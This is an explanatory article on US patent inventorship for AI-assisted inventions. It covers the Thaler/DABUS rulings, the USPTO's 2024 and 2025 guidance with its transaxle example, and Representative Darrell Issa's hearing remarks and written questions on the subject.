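# Darrell Issa on AI-assisted inventions, patent inventorship and USPTO guidance

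## Who can be an inventor under US patent law, and what did the Thaler cases decide?

Darrell Issa, a California Republican, has chaired the House Judiciary subcommittee on courts, intellectual property, artificial intelligence and the internet, which handles patent law, since 2023. He founded Directed Electronics, a maker of car alarms, and has 37 patents to his name, according to the Milken Institute's biographical page *Darrell Issa*. Ocean Tomo, a firm that rates patents, also counted 37 when Issa first led the subcommittee some years earlier, but it counted only seven as active utility patents, the ordinary kind that covers how a thing works. Issa was not on the ballot for his seat in November 2026, and Horton (2026), in *Von Wilpert holds commanding lead over Desmond in closely watched 48th congressional*, reported a Democrat well ahead on election night.

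During this chairmanship, the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), which examines patent applications and grants patents, issued guidance on AI-assisted inventions, meaning inventions that a person makes with the help of an AI system. It issued the first version in February 2024 and replaced it in November 2025. Both versions rest on older law about who counts as an inventor and on a lawsuit by Stephen Thaler, who insisted that he was not the inventor in his own patent applications.

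### What the law asks of an inventor

A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, normally until 20 years after the filing date. In exchange, the inventor must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person in the field to make and use it, a requirement called enablement. Anyone may read the description and, once the patent expires, use the invention. An invention also cannot be patented if it would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field, given what was already known in the field. This test does not depend on how hard the inventor worked, so an invention found through routine testing can still pass.

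Every application must also name an inventor. The Constitution lets Congress grant exclusive rights to "Authors and Inventors". The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Patent Law* (2026) explains that, under the Patent Act, the inventor must make or authorize the application and swear that they believe they are the inventor. Companies own many patents, but they get their rights by assignment from the people who had the idea, so a company can't get rights this way if nobody held them first.

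To decide who had the idea, courts look at conception, which they define as the formation in the inventor's mind of a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) repeats this definition. The inventor needs a particular solution, not just a general goal or a research plan. The idea is complete once a person of ordinary skill could build the invention from it without extensive research or experiment. Building the invention, called "reducing the invention to practice", is a separate act that the inventor can leave to someone else. Inventors can also take advice. In an 1853 case about Samuel Morse's telegraph, the Supreme Court said it made no difference whether an inventor got his information from books or from talking to experts.

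Issa's favorite of his own patents covers an invention he could not manufacture. In an interview that Ocean Tomo quotes, he described a security system inside a car battery that kept anyone from starting the car when the battery would not deliver power. Issa could not make batteries and could not find a battery maker to take on the idea, so the patent never earned him any money.

If an engineer works out such a battery in full and a technician builds it exactly to the engineer's drawings, the engineer is the inventor, having conceived the battery. The technician is not an inventor, however skilled, and neither is the manager who said at the outset that it would be nice to have a car that thieves can't start. If an AI system replaces the engineer and the other two roles stay the same, it becomes unclear whether anyone can be named as an inventor. The result may be an AI-generated invention,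 one whose idea came from an AI system and which no person conceived.

### DABUS at the patent office

The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country, described the facts in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, develops and runs AI systems that he says generate patentable inventions, and he said he had two such inventions. One of the systems is DABUS, which the court spelled out as "Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Science" (other accounts have "Sentience" as the last word).

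In July 2019 Thaler filed two US applications, "Neural Flame" and "Fractal Container". Jones Day's *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human, Not AI* (2022) describes the first as a light beacon that flashes in a new way to attract attention, and the second as a beverage container with a design from fractal geometry. Both applications named DABUS as the sole inventor. Where the form asked for the inventor's last name, Thaler wrote that the invention was "generated by artificial intelligence". He maintained that he had contributed nothing to conception, and that any skilled person could have put DABUS's output into practice.

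The rules required an oath and an owner, so Thaler submitted the inventor's statement on behalf of DABUS and filed a document that purported to assign himself all of the machine's rights as an inventor. He also added a "Statement on Inventorship", which described the system as a "Creativity Machine".

The USPTO treated the applications as incomplete because neither had a valid inventor, and asked Thaler to identify one. He petitioned the office's director to withdraw the request. The office refused, saying that "a machine does not qualify as an inventor", and refused again when he asked it to reconsider. The dispute therefore never reached the question of whether the beacon or the container was new or obvious.

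Thaler sued in the federal district court for the Eastern District of Virginia. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled for the USPTO without a trial, based on the agency's record. She held that an inventor under the Patent Act must be an "individual", and that the plain meaning of that word is a natural person.

For purposes of the lawsuit, the USPTO did not contest Thaler's account of how the inventions came about, and the courts assumed it was true. They decided whether DABUS could legally be an inventor if it had conceived the inventions, without finding that it had done so.

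### The Federal Circuit reads one word

The Federal Circuit affirmed on August 5, 2022. Judge Leonard Stark, writing for a three-judge panel, said the court did not need to consider the nature of invention or the rights of AI systems because the statute's definition of "inventor" settled the case.

Since 2011 the Patent Act has defined an inventor as "the individual" who invented or discovered the subject matter of the invention, or the individuals collectively if there were several. The Act does not define "individual", but in *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), a case about a different statute, the Supreme Court held that the noun ordinarily means a human being unless there is some indication that Congress meant otherwise. Dictionaries give the same meaning. The Dictionary Act, a federal law on how to read other federal laws, also supports this reading because it lists "individuals"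 separately from corporations and other artificial entities.

The court found no sign in the Patent Act that Congress had meant something else, and the Act's wording supported the court's reading. The Act refers to an inventor as "himself or herself", never "itself". It also requires inventors to swear to what they believe. The court declined to decide whether an AI system can form beliefs, but it saw nothing in the record to show that one can, and it noted that Thaler himself had submitted the statements for DABUS. Two older Federal Circuit decisions, which held that corporations and sovereign states cannot be inventors, also supported the court's reading.

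The America Invents Act of 2011 added the definition of an inventor as an "individual" to patent law. Issa was one of the act's original co-sponsors, according to Patent Progress, a site on patent policy.

Thaler argued, among other things, that under section 101 of the Patent Act "whoever" invents something new and useful may obtain a patent, and that "whoever" includes companies elsewhere in the Act. The court answered that section 101 also subjects patents to the Act's other requirements, including its definition of an inventor, and that a company's ability to infringe a patent is no evidence that a non-human can invent.

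He also relied on section 103, the provision on obviousness, under which the way an invention is made does not count against its patentability. On his reading, an otherwise patentable invention should not be refused because a machine produced it. The court disagreed, holding that a rule about how people make inventions does not override a rule about who may be an inventor.

Thaler also argued that patents on AI-generated inventions would serve the purpose of patent law by encouraging innovation and public disclosure. The court called this speculative and said that in any case it could not put a statute's purpose above its unambiguous text. His constitutional argument failed too, because the clause about inventors grants power to Congress, and Congress had exercised that power by passing the Patent Act. None of this shows that the policy argument is wrong. Congress could act on it even though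 judges could not, so the views of a subcommittee chairman like Issa are worth examining.

### What the ruling left open

The court said it was not deciding whether "inventions made by human beings with the assistance of AI" are eligible for patents. That question affects nearly everyone who uses AI in research and does not disclaim credit for the resulting invention. The USPTO issued guidance in 2024 and 2025 to address this question.

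Foley & Lardner (2022), a law firm, pointed out that the earlier decisions against Thaler, in the US and abroad, had rested on conception and the idea that only a human mind can conceive. The Federal Circuit did not discuss conception in *Thaler v. Vidal*. Its decision settles that a machine cannot be an inventor, but gives no guidance on how much of the thinking a human must do to be one.

The USPTO and the courts also did not have to consider what happens when a person in Thaler's position signs as the inventor. The USPTO generally presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors. If Thaler had named himself, his applications would probably have gone on to ordinary examination, and the question of who conceived the beacon would have come up years later, if at all, in a lawsuit over the patent.

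Thaler asked the Supreme Court to review the Federal Circuit's decision. Lawrence Lessig of Harvard Law School and other academics supported him in a brief, quoted by ThePrint, which argued that the decision endangered billions of dollars in investment and contradicted the Patent Act's plain language. The Court declined to hear the case on April 24, 2023, as Managing IP's *SCOTUS rejects plea to review DABUS decision* reported. That refusal does not endorse the Federal Circuit's decision, but the Federal Circuit has exclusive jurisdiction over patent appeals at its level, so its holding is settled law nationwide, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

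Thaler also lost a separate copyright case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, about whether a work needs a human author. The case ended in March 2026, when the Supreme Court refused to review it (Holland & Knight, 2026).

### Other countries

Most other countries that have ruled on DABUS agree with the US. The UK Supreme Court unanimously held that only people can be inventors, as Managing IP's *AI can’t invent, UK Supreme Court rules* reported, and the Congressional Research Service lists similar rulings from the European Patent Office's Board of Appeal and appellate courts in Australia and New Zealand. Japan's Intellectual Property High Court (2025) also ruled against Thaler, leaving AI inventions to legislative policy, and Japan's Supreme Court dismissed the final appeal on March 4, 2026, according to SOFTIC, a Japanese software foundation. South Africa did grant a patent with DABUS as the inventor,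 but this is weak evidence for Thaler's position because South African law does not define "inventor" or require the patent office to examine applications in substance. The Artificial Inventor Project, the website of Thaler's side, also lists grants in Germany and Switzerland, but courts in both countries required a human inventor and let Thaler name himself. The site also lists a further refusal by the European Patent Office's appeal board in February 2026, pending appeals in Canada, South Korea, China, New Zealand and Brazil, and applications awaiting a first examination in India and Singapore.

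### Since *Thaler v. Vidal*

No US appeals court appears to have ruled on AI and patent inventorship since *Thaler v. Vidal*. In its July 2026 survey of the field, the law firm Brooks Kushman (2026) still cited that case as its authority for US law. Patent lawyers are also discussing a different decision, which is about fences.

In *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, decided on April 2, 2026, the Federal Circuit held a fencing manufacturer's patents invalid because they omitted an undisputed co-inventor whom the company could no longer reach. The law allows owners to correct such mistakes, but the company could not do so because the missing co-inventor counted as a "party concerned" in the correction. The court described the issue as one of first impression, according to Law360's *Patent Invalid For Failing To Name Unreachable Inventor, Appeals Court Agrees* (2026). Crowell & Moring's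 *Who Invented That?* notes that the court rejected the argument that one correctly named inventor is enough, so a patent must name every co-inventor.

Volpe Koenig, another law firm, reasoned that if a court accepted an AI system as a joint inventor, any patent that omitted the system would lack a true inventor and would be invalid unless its owner could correct the omission. Under *Thaler v. Vidal*, an AI system cannot be an inventor, so leaving it off does not invalidate a patent. Thaler's supporters called the ruling a danger to investment, but it also protects AI-assisted patents from this challenge. It does not protect a patent that omits a human inventor, such as a colleague who set up the AI system for the specific problem and contributed enough to the idea to qualify.

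## How much must a person contribute under the USPTO's guidance of 2024 and 2025?

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023 gave the USPTO 120 days to publish guidance on inventorship and the use of AI, with worked examples. The office had been collecting opinions on the subject since 2019. In spring 2023 it heard from 32 speakers at two public sessions, and it also received 69 written comments. The commenters disagreed about both the law and what AI systems could do. The American Intellectual Property Law Association wrote that the core ideas and decisions still came from people. FICPI, an international federation of patent attorneys, thought AI was becoming creative enough to make patentable contributions when a human only gave it a problem to work on.

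In its *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, which Director Kathi Vidal issued on February 13, 2024, the USPTO accepted that an AI system might do things that would count as inventorship if a person did them. But because the Patent Act recognizes only human inventors, the office told examiners to look at what the people had contributed. AI-assisted inventions were "not categorically unpatentable", provided that a person had made a significant contribution.

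### A significant contribution to every claim

To define "significant", the office turned to the Pannu factors, a test from a 1998 Federal Circuit case about joint inventors. Each person named as an inventor must:

1. contribute significantly to the conception of the invention or to its reduction to practice;
2. make a contribution that is "not insignificant in quality" when measured against the whole invention;
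3. do more than explain well-known concepts or the state of the art to the real inventors.

Someone who fails any one of these is not an inventor. The office said the words "reduction to practice" do not make someone an inventor just for building the invention. They cover unpredictable fields such as chemistry, where a researcher may have no definite idea of a compound until an experiment has produced it.

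Courts use the factors to decide who counts as an inventor when several people worked on an invention. The USPTO reasoned that "it follows" that one person working with an AI system must meet them too. In effect, examiners were to ask whether the person had contributed enough to be a joint inventor with the AI system, even though the system could not be named as one.

The office applied this test to each claim separately. Claims are the numbered statements that define what a patent covers. An inventor needs to have contributed to only one claim, but every claim needs a significant contribution from at least one human. A person working alone with an AI system therefore had to contribute significantly to every claim.

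The office acknowledged that there was no bright-line test and offered five principles. The first was that using an AI system does not disqualify a person from being an inventor. A person who only presents a problem to the system may not be an inventor of its output, but constructing a prompt "to elicit a particular solution" can be a significant contribution. Recognizing that an output is a good invention is usually not enough, particularly if any skilled person could see its use. Changing the output significantly may be enough, and in some cases a successful experiment with it may be too.

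People who design, build or train an AI system for a specific problem may also be inventors of what it produces. The office relied on a case in which two scientists counted as joint inventors of a cancer treatment that others conceived, because the two had discovered how tumors hold back the immune response. The words "specific problem" seem to exclude developers of general-purpose chatbots. Merely owning or overseeing an AI system does not make anyone an inventor.

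The office argued on policy grounds that patents exist to reward human ingenuity. It worried that patents on inventions "created without human ingenuity" would hinder later human inventors.

### The return to conception

In Executive Order 14179 of January 23, 2025, President Trump told agencies to review the previous administration's AI policies and revise them to promote American leadership. The USPTO, under a new director, John Squires, cited this order when it rescinded the 2024 guidance in full on November 26, 2025. The replacement takes up two pages of the Federal Register, compared with nine for the 2024 guidance.

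Squires mainly objected to applying the Pannu factors, which determine who counts as a joint inventor, to a person working alone. An AI system cannot be a joint inventor because it is not a person, so when one person works with AI, the USPTO said, there is "no joint inventorship question to analyze". That person is either the sole inventor or not an inventor. When two or more people work with AI, examiners still apply the Pannu factors, but only to the people. This seems merely to follow from *Thaler v. Vidal*, and it is tidier than the 2024 reasoning.

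A person working alone must meet the test of conception, as courts have long defined it. They must know every feature listed in the claim and be able to describe the invention with particularity; otherwise, they cannot later prove that they had the complete idea. The USPTO said this standard applies to all inventions, whether or not anyone used AI.

The USPTO classed AI systems with laboratory equipment, software and research databases. It wrote that AI systems may "provide services and generate ideas" but remain tools of the human who conceived the invention. The comparison is weakest when an AI system generates ideas. The office cited cases that let inventors use "the services, ideas, and aid of others", but those cases were about human helpers. A human helper who supplies the entire idea is the inventor, and the office did not discuss what happens when a tool supplies it.

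The 2025 guidance also covers applications first filed abroad. An applicant who files in another country first can often claim the foreign filing date for a later US application, which is called claiming priority. The USPTO accepts the claim only if the two applications share at least one human inventor. It will therefore refuse priority from a foreign application that names an AI system as the sole inventor, as Thaler's South African application did. If the foreign application names both a person and an AI system, the applicant must list only the person in the US. The 2024 guidance had nearly the same rule, but also required the person to have contributed significantly.

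### The transaxle example

In *Inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions*, a USPTO presentation, Kim, Kumar and Sked (2024) worked through one of the office's two official examples. Ruth and Morgan, engineers at a toy company, need a transaxle (the unit that holds the transmission and axle shafts) for a remote-control car. They ask an AI system called Puerto5 to create an original design, with a schematic and a description. Puerto5 returns a design with a two-part casing and a removable transmission held in place by a fastener. The engineers review it and agree that it should work.

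Under the 2024 guidance, they are not inventors. They noticed a need, restated it as a prompt and appreciated the answer, none of which is a significant contribution to conception. Morgan then builds the transaxle exactly to the schematic, with a steel casing, and the company adds a claim to the steel version. That claim also fails, because building a design is not conceiving it and steel is a common material for such parts.

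In a third scenario, the engineers, Ruth and Morgan, ask for alternatives, and Puerto5 suggests a casing that splits horizontally instead of vertically. They experiment with the suggestion and arrive at a different design, an elongated casing that separates in its upper third and holds the transmission in its lower two thirds. Morgan also designs a clip to fasten the transmission. Ruth and Morgan are now proper inventors, even though Puerto5 suggested the horizontal split.

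Under the 2025 guidance, the Pannu factors would still apply to Ruth and Morgan, because there are two of them. Suppose instead that Morgan works alone. In the third scenario, Morgan worked out most of the design and can describe all of it, so Morgan conceived it with the help of a tool. In the first, Morgan had only a goal before typing the prompt, and a goal is not conception. After reading the output, Morgan could describe the transaxle in detail, but had learned the idea from Puerto5 rather than forming it. The better reading is that Morgan is not an inventor, and building the transaxle in steel does not change that. All three scenarios therefore probably have the same results as before.

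The results are more likely to differ in intermediate cases. Suppose Morgan designs only the clip, and Puerto5 designs everything else in the claim. Under the 2024 guidance, the clip might well count as a significant contribution, which would be enough. Under the 2025 guidance, Morgan must have conceived the whole claimed transaxle. A strict reading would find that Morgan did not, making the newer test harder to pass, but a generous reading would find that Morgan conceived the whole by combining the clip with ideas from a tool. The 2025 guidance has no examples that would settle which reading is right.

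Most early commentary did not treat the new test as harder. Kass (2025), in *Squires Says AI Gets No Special Treatment In Patent Process*, reported that attorneys said very little had changed. Rich and Borella (2025), writing on the blog Patent Docs, found a difference only where there is a single human inventor, and suggested that the friendlier tone might matter more than the rules. *USPTO Issues Superseding Guidance on Inventorship for AI-Assisted Inventions*, a commentary on the legal news site Mondaq, suggested that selecting or interpreting an AI system's results "may now suffice". The guidance offers little support for this. The USPTO dropped its 2024 statement that recognizing a good output is usually not enough, but it kept the conception standard behind that statement.

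The office also appears to have withdrawn its inventorship examples. The 2025 notice does not mention them, but the law firm Goodwin's *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) treats them as rescinded along with the 2024 guidance. In April 2026, the USPTO's *Artificial intelligence resources* page listed the transaxle example and the second example, about a cancer drug, in an archive of materials that "are not current". The page listed no new inventorship examples.

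### When nobody conceived the invention

The company could not validly patent the first transaxle, even if it were new, useful and not obvious, because Ruth and Morgan did not conceive it and Puerto5 cannot be an inventor. In 2024, the office said that if no person contributed significantly to a claim, there is no one to name as inventor, and the applicant must cancel or amend the claim. The office did not discuss this situation in its 2025 guidance, but the result is the same, because only a person who conceived the invention can be its inventor.

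A lot may depend on how specific the person's instructions were. *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, summarizes an alert from the law firm Nixon Peabody that contrasts two prompts in cancer research. In the first, a scientist gives an AI system genetic data from patients with a particular cancer and tells it to find genes that meet stated conditions, which helps to show that the system only carried out a human's instructions. In the second, the scientist asks for possible therapies from all cancer genetic data, and would then need to show some creative selection or testing after the system answered.

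If nobody did such work, Nixon Peabody suggests that the company either have people improve the invention further to support a patent application or keep it as a trade secret. Secrecy protects the company, but the public loses the disclosure it is supposed to receive in exchange for a patent.

### Examiners, courts and the criticism of 2025

The USPTO's guidance applies to examiners but does not bind judges. The office wrote in 2024 that its guidance did not have "the force and effect of law", and that examiners would still base rejections, which applicants can appeal, on the underlying law. The 2025 text is also only examination guidance. The next administration could change it again, as IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) points out.

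Examiners also seldom question who is named as an inventor, since both versions keep the usual presumption that an application names the right people. The 2024 guidance told examiners to check the file carefully for evidence to the contrary, and to reject claims to which no named person had contributed enough. The 2025 guidance drops that instruction and expressly calls for rejection only when an application names an AI system or another non-human as an inventor. The law firm Renner Otto's *Again, the USPTO Comes Out with New Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions* says the office handles inventorship questions "basically by ignoring them".

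A challenge is more likely to come in court. Gatto (2025) warned that judges may invalidate some of the patents that the USPTO grants under the new guidance. People accused of infringement have good reason to look for grounds to invalidate a patent, and Crowell & Moring advised them to consider using discovery in the lawsuit to find out how the inventors used AI. If an AI system had conceived the whole invention, the owner could not save the patent by correcting the list of inventors, because there would be no permissible inventor to substitute.

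商傳媒 reported that after *Fortress Iron*, the April 2026 decision about a missing co-inventor, a single claim without a human inventor might invalidate the entire patent, including the claims that people did invent. This reading goes well beyond the decision, since the omitted inventor was human and the case did not involve an AI system.

IPWatchdog made the more practical complaint that the 2025 guidance gives examiners a clear rule for new applications but does not help a judge who must work out years later, when the evidence may be gone, who conceived what. An engineer who picks one of several AI designs, and can explain why it works and the others do not, has in substance described the invention. But companies tend to keep the chosen design and throw away the rejected ones, which were the best evidence of the engineer's judgment.

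The same article contains a good reply, which is that courts presume a granted patent is valid and require clear and convincing evidence to overturn it. Records too thin to show who conceived the invention don't give a challenger that evidence. But this does not help an owner whose potential licensee wants proof before signing, or one in a derivation proceeding, which decides whether an applicant took the invention from someone else. There, according to IPWatchdog, the owner has to show who invented what.

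In a comment on IPWatchdog's *USPTO Issues New AI Inventorship Guidance, Snubs Vidal's Approach* (2025), an anonymous reader raised a more basic objection: the office refers to cases with a single inventor, when a project with only one human may have no inventor at all. This is a little unfair to the legal test, since the test in the 2025 guidance is whether that person conceived the invention, but it is a fair criticism of the office's practice, because examiners presume that the person did.

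No court has yet resolved how much a person must contribute to an AI-assisted invention. In April 2026, the USPTO still listed the 2025 text as its only current guidance on inventorship, and in mid-November 商傳媒 reported that judges had not yet taken a position on its approach. The law firm Fredrikson's *Revised Artificial Intelligence Guidance in Play; so Now What?* advises inventors, much as the firm did in 2024, to keep a log of what the people contributed and what the AI system did.

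## Does Issa think AI-assisted inventions should be patentable?

Issa thinks AI-assisted inventions should be patentable as long as a person came up with the idea. He took that position in April 2024, and in March 2026 he praised the USPTO for its newer guidance. He has been much less clear about AI-generated inventions, which he has mostly raised in questions to witnesses. He also tends to discuss patents and copyright together, so some of his strongest remarks are about music and video.

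### A prediction and some questions in 2023

The subcommittee questioned Kathi Vidal, then the USPTO's director, on April 27, 2023, three days after the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's case. In his opening statement, printed in the House Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (2023), Issa said that products men and women would invent today "certainly will be conceived of and refined by machines" tomorrow. Conception is the legal test of inventorship, so on a literal reading Issa was predicting inventions that nobody could patent under existing law. He did not draw that conclusion, and neither he nor Vidal then discussed the inventorship test.

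AI also came up in a discussion of patent eligibility, a separate requirement that excludes subject matter such as abstract ideas and natural phenomena, no matter who discovered it. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, asked why Congress would let the courts put whole fields off limits, and gave AI as one example. Issa later told Vidal he presumed that she would welcome an expansion of patentability, "including in AI". She said she would be glad to work with Congress on any bill about AI or eligibility. Issa replied that the subcommittee intended to define these areas, and that for AI some of the results "might be contractions of expectations". He did not explain whose expectations. The remark suggests that he saw some limit, but it is too vague to count as a position on AI-assisted inventions.

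At an October 19, 2023 hearing on competition with China, Issa asked William Hannas, a former CIA officer and the lead analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, about a much stricter policy. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *IP and Strategic Competition with China* (2023), Issa asked whether Congress should refuse patents, trademarks and copyrights for anything produced with generative AI or "not produced by human being in a substantial portion", and how it would enforce such a policy.

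Issa asked about the policy but did not say he favored it. His question also grouped together two very different kinds of inventions. A ban on everything produced with generative AI would cover both a drug that a chemist conceived with some help from a chatbot and one that a chatbot designed alone.

Hannas answered, "I haven't thought about that problem, no". He then predicted sentient AI and said society would have to grant it rights. Whether an AI system has rights is separate from whether its user can patent what it produces, so Issa did not get a usable answer.

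Issa then described a scenario to Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. In it, China runs an AI system for months and files up to millions of patent claims, which box in anyone who tries to really invent something. Jensen found this plausible and said a court ruling against a phony patent ten years later would come too late. In his opening statement that day, Issa had said the Chinese government was already using AI to "box off" real inventors from their own intellectual property. He had not yet said what Americans who invent with AI should be able to patent.

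### "Thought of by man, assisted by machine"

Issa came closest to answering this question on April 10, 2024, at a subcommittee hearing on protection for AI-assisted inventions and creative works, two months after the USPTO issued its 2024 guidance. The House Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2024) is the hearing transcript. Issa opened by warning that if the country granted no protection to patents, trademarks and copyrights "somehow produced by AI", it might find itself dismantling the system that had made it the most innovative in history.

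Just after describing a Billy Joel music video in which AI put the singer's younger faces on actors, Issa promised that the subcommittee would be "forward leaning" about protecting "these creations". The promise was most directly about creative works, but he then asked all the witnesses, two of whom had come to talk about patents, how far Congress could go in protecting "creations thought of by man, assisted by machine". He said such creations "need to be protected", and that he did not want to turn everything over to the machine or devalue what he called old-fashioned creation.

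For patents, this is close to existing law. Both versions of the USPTO's guidance allow patents on inventions that a person conceived, which is what "thought of by man" means. Issa warned about granting no protection at all, but neither the USPTO nor any of the four witnesses proposed that for AI-assisted work. "Somehow produced by AI" is broader than "thought of by man" and could include inventions that no person conceived. Issa did not say whether he meant to include them.

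He may have thought he didn't need to. In the same statement, he criticized the Copyright Office for refusing to protect works that are entirely AI-generated. He said his staff's research had found "no such thing at this time as 100 percent AI generated", because someone always has to tell the system what they want and how they want it. If the same is true of inventions, Congress has no purely AI-generated ones to address.

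The premise does not carry over well to patents, even if it is literally true. A patent depends on whether the human input amounted to conception, and often it will not. A person who instructs an AI system has not necessarily conceived what it produces. In the USPTO's transaxle example, two engineers asked an AI system for an original design and got one. The design was not "100 percent AI generated" in Issa's sense, since they wrote the prompt, but under the 2024 guidance they were still not its inventors.

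Both patent witnesses made the stronger claim that AI could not yet invent without substantial human help. Claire Laporte, an intellectual property fellow and former head of intellectual property at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, said there was "absolutely no chance" of simply prompting an AI system to create a biological invention. She did not believe Thaler's claim that his system had invented things unprompted. Joshua Landau, senior counsel at the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, also did not think AI in the patent field had reached that point. He added that if it did, the question would become much more important.

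Both were describing the AI of early 2024. By 2026, researchers were publishing mathematical results whose main ideas came from AI. Mathematical results are abstract ideas and cannot themselves be patented, but these cases make it harder to assume that a person must have supplied the central idea of a new drug or material.

The comparison with mathematics has limits. A computer can check a proof, but, as Laporte told the subcommittee, someone has to make and test a new biological product, and usually a person has to work out how. People in biology therefore have more to do after the AI system has answered, but whether this makes them inventors depends on what they do. Confirming that an enzyme works as the system predicted is usually not conception, whereas redesigning it after a failed test may well be.

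### The dispute over the 2024 guidance

Laporte, who had spent decades as a patent litigator, wanted the USPTO to rescind the 2024 guidance. She agreed that only a person can conceive an invention, but she objected to a special inquiry into the role of AI.

Laporte began with the Patent Act's rule that an invention does not lose its patentability because of how someone made it. Under the guidance, she said, an invention might be patentable if scientists made it by old methods but not if they made it with AI, which she called "completely nonsensical". Thaler had relied on the same provision, and the Federal Circuit had held that it does not override the rule about who may be an inventor. The USPTO could have given Laporte the same answer, that it was asking who had contributed to the invention, not how the invention was made.

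But Laporte's argument was better than Thaler's. He wanted a patent with no human inventor, while she was defending people who had done inventive work. The 2024 guidance also treated those people differently because of their tools, applying the Pannu factors to a scientist working alone with an AI system but not to one working alone with a microscope.

Laporte also warned that lawsuits would cost more because every patent case would involve new arguments about which tools the inventors had used and how much they had relied on AI. The guidance did not define AI, so she feared these arguments could extend to computational tools biologists had been using for decades. Kevin Kiley, a California Republican, shared the concern and wondered what discovery would look like once using "too much AI" became a way to attack a patent. Laporte thought companies might respond by avoiding the most efficient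 methods, or by using them and keeping quiet about it.

Landau replied that inventorship disputes were nothing new. Applicants already swear that they are the inventors, and he did not think it was "a huge ask" for them to swear that they had truly conceived the invention. Landau was right about the source of the problem, because the guidance did not bind courts, and a defendant could argue that nobody conceived an invention whether or not the USPTO had written anything about AI. Laporte was right that the inquiry would be expensive, but rescinding the guidance could not eliminate it.

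Laporte said that under the 2024 guidance, a company developing an antibody drug might have to disclose that a mouse had played an inventive role. To develop these drugs, scientists traditionally inject a mouse with the substance they want to target, then screen the antibodies it produces for the ones they need.

This description of the guidance was exaggerated. The document was about AI systems, and the USPTO rarely asked applicants for information about inventorship. But the example shows that scientists can make useful inventions without picturing the result beforehand. The example applies best when an AI system proposes many candidates and people design the tests and choose among the results, and less well when the system also picks the target and produces a single finished molecule.

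Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, asked about a more modern example, Google's publicly available predictions of protein structures. Laporte said that everyone in the field now used such tools and that an applicant might not even think to mention them. Lofgren thought Laporte had made "a powerful case" about the guidance.

Laporte's claim about other countries was weaker. She said the US was the only country to focus on inventorship "in this way" and that this put it at a competitive disadvantage, but several other countries had already refused to accept DABUS as an inventor. She may have meant only the detailed inquiry into how much a person had contributed. But when Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, asked what other countries did, Laporte said she was admitted to practice only in the US and would have to get back to Ross.

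Landau defended asking who had conceived the invention. He took his test from the Register of Copyrights, who in 1966 had asked whether a computer was "merely being an assisting instrument" or had itself conceived and carried out the work. Landau thought that the same question suited patents. Complete human creations should stay protectable, completely AI-made ones should not, and courts could use the existing law of inventorship to sort out the cases in between. (He had further arguments about obviousness and about floods of applications, which belong with the proposals for changing the law.)

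Kiley asked why the law needed this inquiry at all if the obviousness test already took account of AI tools. Landau answered that the law allows only humans to be inventors. This is correct, but it does not explain why the law should be that way. Elsewhere he gave the reason that patents exist to encourage progress and AI does not need the same economic incentives as people.

The weakness of that reason is that the company using the AI system does respond to incentives. It may have to spend heavily on testing a drug after a person or an AI system has come up with the idea. Landau did not address this at the hearing, but Issa raised it with him afterwards in writing.

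### Issa's written questions

In his first question, Issa noted that some industries must invest heavily to turn a discovery into a product, even when AI helped with the discovery. He asked how Landau would respond to people who feared that restricting patents "such as for AI use" would hurt those industries. His second question was whether uncertainty from the USPTO's case-by-case inquiry into human contribution would discourage investment. In both questions, Issa described other people's concerns, so he thought the concerns needed an answer but did not necessarily agree with them.

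In *Questions from Chairman Issa for Joshua Landau*, Landau replied that there was no restriction to worry about, because AI could not yet propose a patentable idea without a significant human contribution, and the USPTO had said that using AI does not stop a person from qualifying as an inventor.

If AI learned to invent independently, Landau would still leave patent law unchanged and use other means to reward investment. Companies could rely on trade secrets or on being first to market, and the government could offer prizes. Congress could also create a special right, as it has done for boat hulls and semiconductor designs. For drugs, he suggested a period of market exclusivity from the Food and Drug Administration, and pointed out that drug makers already get five years of data exclusivity whether or not they have a patent.

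This is a serious answer to Issa's first question because it separates paying for development from deciding who invented something. But it is incomplete, since five years is much shorter than a patent term and most industries have no regulator that could grant an equivalent.

On the second question, Landau said that critics had misread the guidance. The USPTO trusts applicants to name the right inventors and would look further only if it had evidence of a problem, as when Thaler announced that a machine was the inventor. That should reassure a company applying for a patent, but it does little to address Laporte's concern about court cases years later, where an opponent has every reason to distrust the applicant.

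Issa did not choose between the two witnesses. He said that Congress has long wanted to prevent excessive litigation, but he was replying to a copyright professor. At the end of the hearing, he said that the witnesses wanted Congress to do nothing "except perhaps undo what has already been done". He saw "a lot of potential wisdom in that", but said that the subcommittee would keep watching for harm. These closing remarks were sympathetic to Laporte, but Issa did not call for rescinding the guidance.

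### The guidance changes, and Issa approves

The USPTO rescinded the 2024 guidance 19 months after the hearing, but there is no sign that the hearing influenced the decision. Laporte got the rescission she had asked for, and a single standard for all inventions regardless of the tools used. Landau's question also remains relevant, because inventorship under the 2025 guidance depends on whether a person conceived the invention. On a strict reading, though, the new test may be harder for a company like Ginkgo to pass when one scientist works alone.

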